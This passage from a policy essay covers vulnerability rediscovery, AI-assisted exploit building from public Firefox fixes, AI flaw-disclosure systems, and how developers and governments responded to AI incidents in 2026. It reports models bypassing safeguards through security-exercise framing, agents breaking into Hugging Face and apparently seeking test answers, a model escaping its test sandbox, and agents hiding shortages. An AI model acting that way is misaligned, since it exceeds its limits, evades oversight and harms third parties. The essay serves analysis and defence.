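| Flaws studied | 2,679 that people had reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL | About 200 that a private research group had turned into working attacks |
| What counts as rediscovery | A second party reports the flaw, usually before the fix is public | Someone outside the group finds the flaw and makes it public |
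| Rediscovered within three months | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android | 0.87% |
| Rediscovered within a year | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android | 5.76% |

The studies' results differ partly because they covered different flaws. People who report flaws to vendors often use automated tools that feed a program junk data until it crashes, and people with similar tools find similar flaws. The private group wanted flaws that would stay secret and useful, and may have used methods that few others did. Easy flaws also have more finders. Bugcrowd, a company that pays people to find flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

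Both figures are probably too low. Hardly anyone reports a flaw after its fix is out, so Herr and colleagues would miss most later rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the RAND data measure how often secret flaws become public rather than how often anyone rediscovers them. If a foreign spy agency had found one of the group's flaws and kept quiet, RAND could not have counted that rediscovery.

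Even the higher figures mean that most flaws had only one known finder. More searchers would help, but any particular flaw could stay hidden for a long time. The flaws in the RAND study lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. If a flaw has a 5.76% chance of becoming public in a year, twice as many independent searchers would raise that to about 11%, and ten times as many to about 45%.

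AI tools have greatly increased the search for software flaws. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked and submitted the first vulnerability, the model had found fifty more ways to crash the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked the researchers to send everything at once, including crashes that might not be security problems, and the researchers submitted 112 reports. AI models also find flaws that earlier tools missed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a flaw in how the browser handles tables that automated testing had missed for years.

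The 2017 rates are therefore a poor guide to the present. Two people who run the same model on the same program will probably find many of the same flaws, and even models from different developers make the same errors more often than chance would explain. A vendor that receives a report today should assume that someone else could find the flaw within weeks. Schneier writes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) that a rumour of a flaw can be enough for AI agents to find it, which makes it hard for open-source projects to keep a flaw private while they fix it.

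The same probably applies to developers who use AI to look for faults in their own models. A hundred developers using the same testing tool would all find the faults it tends to detect, and might all miss the same rare one. A few developers using different methods could produce more warnings.

### How can a warning spread the danger?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing vulnerabilities does much good in the long run. If nobody else would have found a flaw for years, publishing it exposes users who are slow to install the fix to attacks that might never have happened. Low rediscovery rates support this worry. The worry was less pressing when few attackers had the skill to turn a published fix into an attack. Even the experts in the RAND study took a median of 22 days after finding a flaw to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw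 to attack a computer.

Open-source software is especially exposed because a fix can become public before users can install it. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public code before it releases the version that contains them. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, and Mozilla normally keeps the related bug reports private for months after the fix ships. This hides a fix from someone skimming the list of changes, but not from an AI model that can examine every change.

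Frontier models could already turn security fixes into working exploits. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits on its own, according to Anthropic. It also built eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. At the time, an attacker would have needed access to a restricted model to match these results.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which tested whether an open-weight model could do the same. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker. They gave GLM-5.3 a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work without help for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would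 steal a file from anyone who visited.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

The published fixes were not always enough to build an attack, and the attacks on the most recent versions also used a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 version, and Epoch AI published its results two days later. The $1,000 figure also leaves out the cost of preparing the experiment, which brought the total for Firefox to over $100,000. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much again. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better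 instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

These results show that the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it has become dangerous, though they don't show that Mozilla should stop publishing fixes, which users need. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes enter the public code at random times during the week, they wait an average of three and a half days for the next release, while GLM-5.3 never needed more than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which works only if the project can do some of its development in secret.

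### Did the head start with Mythos Preview work?

In April 2026, Anthropic applied the idea of a private period to a whole capability by giving only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what a well-prepared team could do with the time. Firefox 150, released that month, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that the bugs were of familiar kinds but unusually numerous. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, and one of them was 20 years old. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that "Defenders finally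 have a chance to win, decisively."

GLM-5.3 ended this head start about five months later, with much weaker safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple tricks in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

It is hard to say how much safer the five months made everyone, because the 10,000 vulnerabilities include all those that defenders found, whether or not they repaired them. Firefox is also a favourable case, since it has an experienced security team and updates automatically on most users' machines. A volunteer who maintains a small program might need months just to read the reports.

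Even after this effort, Epoch AI's attacks worked on Firefox, so at least one useful flaw had either survived the search or entered the code since. Attackers can also study each fix that Mozilla publishes before users receive it. The repairs that defenders made with their head start were still almost certainly worthwhile, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 would otherwise have had hundreds more flaws to choose from.

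The arrangement also depended on Anthropic being the only developer with the capability. Defenders get the full lag only if every developer that has the capability holds it back, which becomes less likely as more developers reach the frontier.

### Is there a similar system for flaws in AI models?

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by researchers in AI and computer security, argues that developers can't find all the important flaws in their own models and need a better way to hear from outsiders. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules for how researchers should behave. It also asks developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise not to sue people who investigate in good faith. Finally, it proposes a shared system for passing each report to all the developers it might concern.

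*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows how far off that was. It compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven questions and another had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that the developers' reporting systems existed, and people often use social media instead to share tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

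Eight of the 12 systems involve some coordination with other organisations, but recipients don't share reports by default. This is a serious problem when a flaw affects many models at once, which Longpre and colleagues call a universal flaw. Whoever finds one has to identify every affected developer and fill in a different form for each. Some finders will probably tell one or two large companies and give up.

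FLARE-AI, the system they built in response, lets a finder fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, and an early demonstration was online by June 2026. It could save finders a lot of work, but it can't make a developer read a report or fix anything, and sending a report to others is optional.

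Some developers also share information directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement left out the Chinese companies that make most of the best open-weight models. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would cover many more organisations.

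So far, public announcements may have done more than any of these channels. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its old test records. A public announcement reaches every developer at once, including those outside industry groups. But it is a bad way to share a trick that anyone could use to make a model help with an attack.

### Where does the comparison fail?

Coordinated disclosure suits such tricks quite well. The finder can tell the affected developers, give them a few weeks to block the trick, and then publish it so that others can check their models. Giving each trick an identifier would help, as it does in software, because two developers may describe the same trick so differently that neither realises the other has seen it.

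Giving developers a private period to fix a flaw before it is published works less well for faults in a model's own behaviour, because these have no simple patch. A programmer can usually find the lines of code that cause a software flaw, change them, and run the attack again to see whether it still works. An AI model that falsifies stock records has no such lines to change. The developer can retrain the model, change its instructions or add a monitoring system, but none of these proves that the fault has gone, and retraining may only teach the model to hide it. When a 90-day private period ends, the developer may have no reliable fix to publish with the warning.

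Distributing a fix can be easier or much harder for AI models than for other software. The developer of a closed model can change it on its own servers, so every customer has the new version within hours without installing anything, as they would have to with a browser. With an open-weight model, the old version stays in circulation after the developer publishes a corrected one. Careful operators will switch if they hear about the problem, but criminals who exploit the old version's flaws will keep it, and a contractor who built a product on it two years ago may never learn that it has a problem.

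It is also harder to know whom to warn about a flaw in an AI model. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, companies can check whether their products contain OpenSSL. Two AI models can share a flaw without sharing any code, so nobody can find the affected models by checking a list of components. Each developer has to test its own model, which means a good warning should include a test that others can run. Developers may be reluctant to run a test written by a competitor or by a developer in a rival country, and even more reluctant to report the result.

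Secrecy is also less useful for many AI faults. A private period makes sense if attackers could exploit the information. But a criminal gains little from learning that a hospital supplier's ordering agent hides shortages, while every other supplier with a similar agent needs to know at once. Publishing such cases has some risks. The transcripts can end up in other models' training data, as Sydney's did, and news of an impressive failure may encourage rivals to build something equally capable. These are usually weak reasons to wait. If a follower is four months behind, a ninety-day delay would take up most of that time, and the follower might have finished training a model with the same fault before the warning came out.

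## Do warnings lead to action when many developers must act?

Within weeks of its agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed how it trains and tests its models. Governments moved more slowly, and by early December they had done very little that would restrain a follower planning to publish its model's weights.

### What makes a warning work?

The 2026 LessWrong analysis that calls for a halt to AI development lists eight conditions for a warning to produce a strong response. The last column of this table adds the probable effect of fast diffusion on each.

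| Condition | Meaning | Probable effect of fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Helps, because more systems are in use |
| Timely | It happens early enough to prevent something worse | Hurts, because followers soon have the same capability |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Little effect on any single event |
| Sudden | The harm comes all at once | Hurts, if many smaller failures come first |
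| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need convincing | Hurts, for the same reason |
| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Helps a little for cyberattacks, hurts for most other harms |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Hurts, because people want AI to defend against other people's AI |
| Response ready | Someone has a workable policy prepared | Hurts, because fewer policies work once weights are public |

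Backlash is the most disputed condition, because it is essential only to people who, like the writers, think anything less than a halt would be unsafe.

Rivalry can also be a reason to ignore a warning. In September 2026, after OpenAI paused some of its training for the second time, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). This argument becomes more persuasive as the followers get closer.

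The last condition matters because a shock tends to speed up plans that somebody already had. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, as some American officials had already wanted to do. Similarly, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the US government order companies to shut down dangerous AI systems, became famous because of the Hugging Face breach, but its draft is dated July 13, three days before the company disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

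### Do people get used to small failures?

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure show that a run of incidents can weaken the next warning. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company stopped the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved, although the criminals never touched the pipeline's controls. People reacted much more to the disruption of daily life than to the attackers' skill.

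Both attacks happened before capable AI agents existed. Since then, hackers have used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and others have used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies. In July 2026, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. A slightly worse attack next year would not surprise anyone who has followed these events. To shock them, an attack would have to do far more damage or show AI doing something they had thought impossible. Fast diffusion gives more people the same tools, so people will probably see more small attacks before a large one.

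*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay in a personal newsletter, describes AI incidents that drew little or no reaction. It says the 2025 espionage campaign was all but forgotten by the new year. It also includes Anthropic's April 2026 report that Mythos Preview had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction. The essay is a bit too pessimistic, since the debate about Mythos Preview probably helped to produce a US executive order less than two months later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

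An event can also surprise some people and not others. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it an "open secret" among AI developers that something like the Hugging Face breach was coming. The breach can't have changed many minds in the laboratories, but it clearly surprised people in Washington.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure that does no harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project, who had neglected to investigate a possible fault before launch. One group read that the mission succeeded, another that the fault appeared but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the sun the right way, and a third that the fault ruined the mission. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as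 the successful one and much more highly than the one who failed, although all three had made the same decision.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might wreck its wheels. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though they had the same information about the danger as everyone else.

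NASA made this mistake with real spacecraft. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. In October 2002, a piece hit one of the boosters on the shuttle Atlantis, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, another piece made a hole in Columbia's wing, and all seven astronauts died on the way home. OpenAI's staff may have reasoned much the same way in June 2026, when they saw their agents misbehaving on an internal server and let the test continue.

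### Can small failures make institutions safer?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more hopeful about small failures. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become safer largely through trial and error, because nobody can predict most dangers, and that trying to prevent every error in advance also keeps societies from learning. If he is right, a world with many AI developers and many small accidents could build up the habits, laws and repair teams it would need to handle a larger one.

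In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied how the records of organisations that launched rockets into orbit changed with experience between 1957 and 2004. Failures improved later launches more than successes did, and the lessons from failures faded more slowly. Organisations also learned from each other's failures, which is encouraging for an industry with many developers, but they learned more from large failures than from small ones.

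These results fit with Dillon and Tinsley's. People learn from events that they regard as failures, and a rocket explosion is hard to regard as anything else and hard to hide. When an AI agent ends up on a government website and does no damage, the incident is much easier to count as a success or keep quiet about.

Some industries have learned to treat harmless events as failures. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, American investigators examine air crashes so thoroughly that fatal accidents happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. AI developers probably could not do the same, according to the same source. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking pipe. Nobody can trace an AI model's behaviour in such detail, so developers retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

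This is a fair description of faults inside a model, but it omits faults in the security around the model. OpenAI could find out how its agents reached the internet and close that route. Repeated small accidents are therefore likely to improve developers' security faster than they improve the models' goals.

Repeated accidents can also keep attention on a problem. In August 2026, after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins of their own, Ted Lieu, one of the kill switch bill's sponsors, said the continuing hacks made passing it more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It is harder to dismiss the same kind of accident when several companies have it within weeks than when one company has it once. The same accidents spread over ten years might have had less effect.

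Whether trial and error works for AI depends mostly on how bad the errors get. The writers who want a halt would presumably accept that societies have learned from crashes and explosions, but they object that nobody would survive the AI failure they fear, so nobody could learn from it.

### Why did nuclear operators learn from each other?

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised the problem after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so no serious damage followed. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged his colleagues to warn other plants. One of those plants was Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same company, but no clear warning reached its operators. In March 1979, a valve stuck open there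 too, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

Later that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects reports of unusual events from every plant, works out which events matter to other plants, and sends out the lessons. It also inspects each plant about every two years and grades it. The chief executives hear each other's grades at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

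The companies had unusually good reasons to cooperate:

- A second accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the Institute *Hostages of Each Other*.
- Federal law required all of them to contribute if an accident at one plant cost more than its own insurance covered.
- They mostly sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they lost little by helping each other.
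- The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that ignored its colleagues. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, criticism from the Institute achieved little for years. The company's leaders left only after the Commission had shut the plant down in 1987, when operators had been sleeping on duty, and the Institute had then complained to the company's board.

The first reason applies to the leading AI companies to some extent. OpenAI's accident led to questions about its competitors, and officials in the United States and Europe have examined Anthropic as well. But AI companies compete for the same customers, so a rival's accident may bring them business. They have no shared insurance, and no regulator can close a company that ignores its peers.

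Fast diffusion weakens even the first reason. A nuclear operator couldn't stay in business if the public turned against nuclear power. But if Americans turned against AI, a Chinese company could keep publishing its models, and people could keep running the copies they already had. A nuclear plant also takes years to build, so the Institute always knew who its members should be. An AI institute would have new potential members every month and might never hear of most of them.

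### What did AI companies do after the July breach?

OpenAI acted first, stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers right after the breach. It allowed each kind of work to resume once that work was safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

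The new rules directly address the mistake OpenAI made in June. If a monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a significant cost that a follower with a smaller budget might not want to pay.

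It is unclear how much of this was a response to the breach. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and its own policy required it to pause development in that case.

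OpenAI paused training again in late September, after more of its agents had misbehaved. It resumed on October 1 with no internet access for its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. So the pauses led to improvements, but they were too short to solve the problem.

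Competition probably helps explain why they were short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic didn't join the August pause, saying that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause in similar circumstances but withdrew the promise in February. Its reason, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, was that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead.

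This argument is stronger when the lag is short. If a competitor is two months behind, the leader loses about a quarter of its lead by pausing for two weeks. A six-month pause to repair a difficult fault would put it four months behind. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead.

Followers can also act on warnings. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the company gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that scores 81% can still do plenty of harm, and because Moonshot has published the weights, others can try to train the missing skills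 back in.

Still, Moonshot did this although its competitors hadn't agreed to do the same, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in early December. If removing the material reduces general ability so little, other followers might do it too, though they would have to remove far more to make a large difference.

### Which government measures are in force?

Most of the government responses that people discussed in 2026 were proposals, promises or voluntary arrangements.

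| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US review of models before release | In force since June, voluntary | Developers who choose to take part |
| EU powers to inspect, restrict and fine | In force since August | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU |
| EU investigations of the breaches | Planned | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill before Congress | Large companies that host their own models |
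| US and Chinese incident channel | Announced in September | The two governments |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed in November | Six countries and ten companies |

The US review began before the July breach. Under an order Trump signed on June 2, developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The order also sets no penalty for developers that don't take part, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

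A voluntary review does little about open-weight models. The Decoder names five companies that have agreed to submit models: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which aren't on that list and have little reason to give an American agency a month's notice. Yet a review before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them afterwards.

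The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their AI systems, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The government could order a shutdown after an incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company only if its system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and is available to others through a hosted service or something similar. This would exclude most followers at first. The Department of Homeland Security could change the definitions each year, and would have to consider how developers make their weights available. Even so, no company can obey an order to shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

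The bill might not even have covered the Hugging Face breach. It leaves out anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached another company's computers, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. Congress could easily remove the doubt by covering any test that affects outsiders.

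As of November 26, Congress had not passed Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, which he hoped to pass before the new Congress met (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Two months earlier, Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for voting on any of them (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

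The European Union already has stronger powers. It can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The investigations could become the first real test of whether a warning leads to enforcement. Some lawyers argue, however, that the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July breach was reportable under the law but future incidents may not be.

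International agreements have gone less far. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could be very useful, because the two countries have nearly all the leading developers and the main followers. But each government can pass on only the incidents it knows about, and companies in both countries might hide their worst failures.

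Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on November 9, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Shared alerts could still help the companies that signed learn from each other's accidents without waiting for others to join.

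All of this is slow compared with the spread of capabilities. If open-weight models take the usual four to eight months to catch up with the models that attacked Hugging Face, they will do so between mid-November 2026 and mid-March 2027. A law passed in spring 2027 would be quick for Congress but would still come after the capability had spread.

### Are governments trying to fix the wrong problem?

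The law professor Kate Klonick argues that the most popular response to the breach is misdirected. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), she says OpenAI described its own security failure as proof of how powerful its models are. The technology historian Lee Vinsel calls this sort of thing "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises its products. Klonick sees even OpenAI's offer of defensive tools to Hugging Face as a way to win a customer.

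If lawmakers believe this story, they will write laws for machines that are too powerful to control, such as requirements for kill switches. Klonick thinks the evidence shows a more ordinary failure, in which a company turned off safeguards, built a leaky test environment and harmed a third party while no outsider was checking. She would rather have compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and clear liability for harm to others. She also worries that a bad law would be hard to replace.

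Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour instead of the managers' decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the dangerous experiments happened before any release, so laws about public products don't cover them.

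Klonick is right that the kill switch bill is a poor match for the July breach. OpenAI could already switch off its own models, but it didn't know they were attacking anyone. The bill would also require incident reports and make companies preserve records after a shutdown order, though, which is close to part of what she wants.

Her account of the cause is also incomplete. Someone may have left a security gap, but most software doesn't exploit such gaps to look for the answers to a test. Better security would have prevented this breach, but it would do less to prevent one by a more capable model, or by the same model at a company with weaker security. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls the breach a security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but also one with implications well beyond one model or company.

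Her proposals do have an advantage when capabilities spread quickly, because any company can adopt a standard for safe testing, including companies that later publish their models' weights. Liability would also give careless followers a reason to be careful, as long as their victims could find out whom to sue.

### How many people have to agree?

Some responses, such as withholding a dangerous capability, work only if every developer joins in. The more developers there are, the more likely at least one will refuse, as with the unilateralist's curse. Companies that get the capability later may also be less willing to join in than the first few, because they have less to lose and more to gain from attention.

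A refusal to act on a warning can also be permanent if the developer publishes its model's weights. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, according to Klonick. The government could reverse that decision, and Anthropic could restore access once it had permission. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model in this way. A company can delay publishing the weights if a warning comes beforehand, but once they are public, the best anyone can do is prepare for the model's misuse.

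Other responses help even if only some developers take part. If OpenAI monitors its agents better, they become safer whatever Moonshot does, and a hospital can check its ordering agent without a treaty. Since only partial action can happen quickly when there are many developers, these are probably the responses to prepare first.

Only one party has to be willing to make a failure public, so having more companies helps with disclosure. OpenAI itself learned of the July breach from the victim's announcement. Outside evaluators also have reasons to report failures. In September, Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

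Rivals benefit from each other's embarrassment, though this makes them biased witnesses. Anthropic's research on GLM-5.3's ability to attack computers helped defenders but also made a competitor look dangerous. Victims aren't always eager to complain. Hugging Face's chief executive was gracious to OpenAI after the breach, and Klonick points out that neither company called for regulation.

A single dominant developer would find it much easier to keep a failure secret. Hugging Face could publish its account because it was a separate company with its own records. If OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, the breach might have stayed internal, like the takeover of a server by OpenAI's agents a week earlier.
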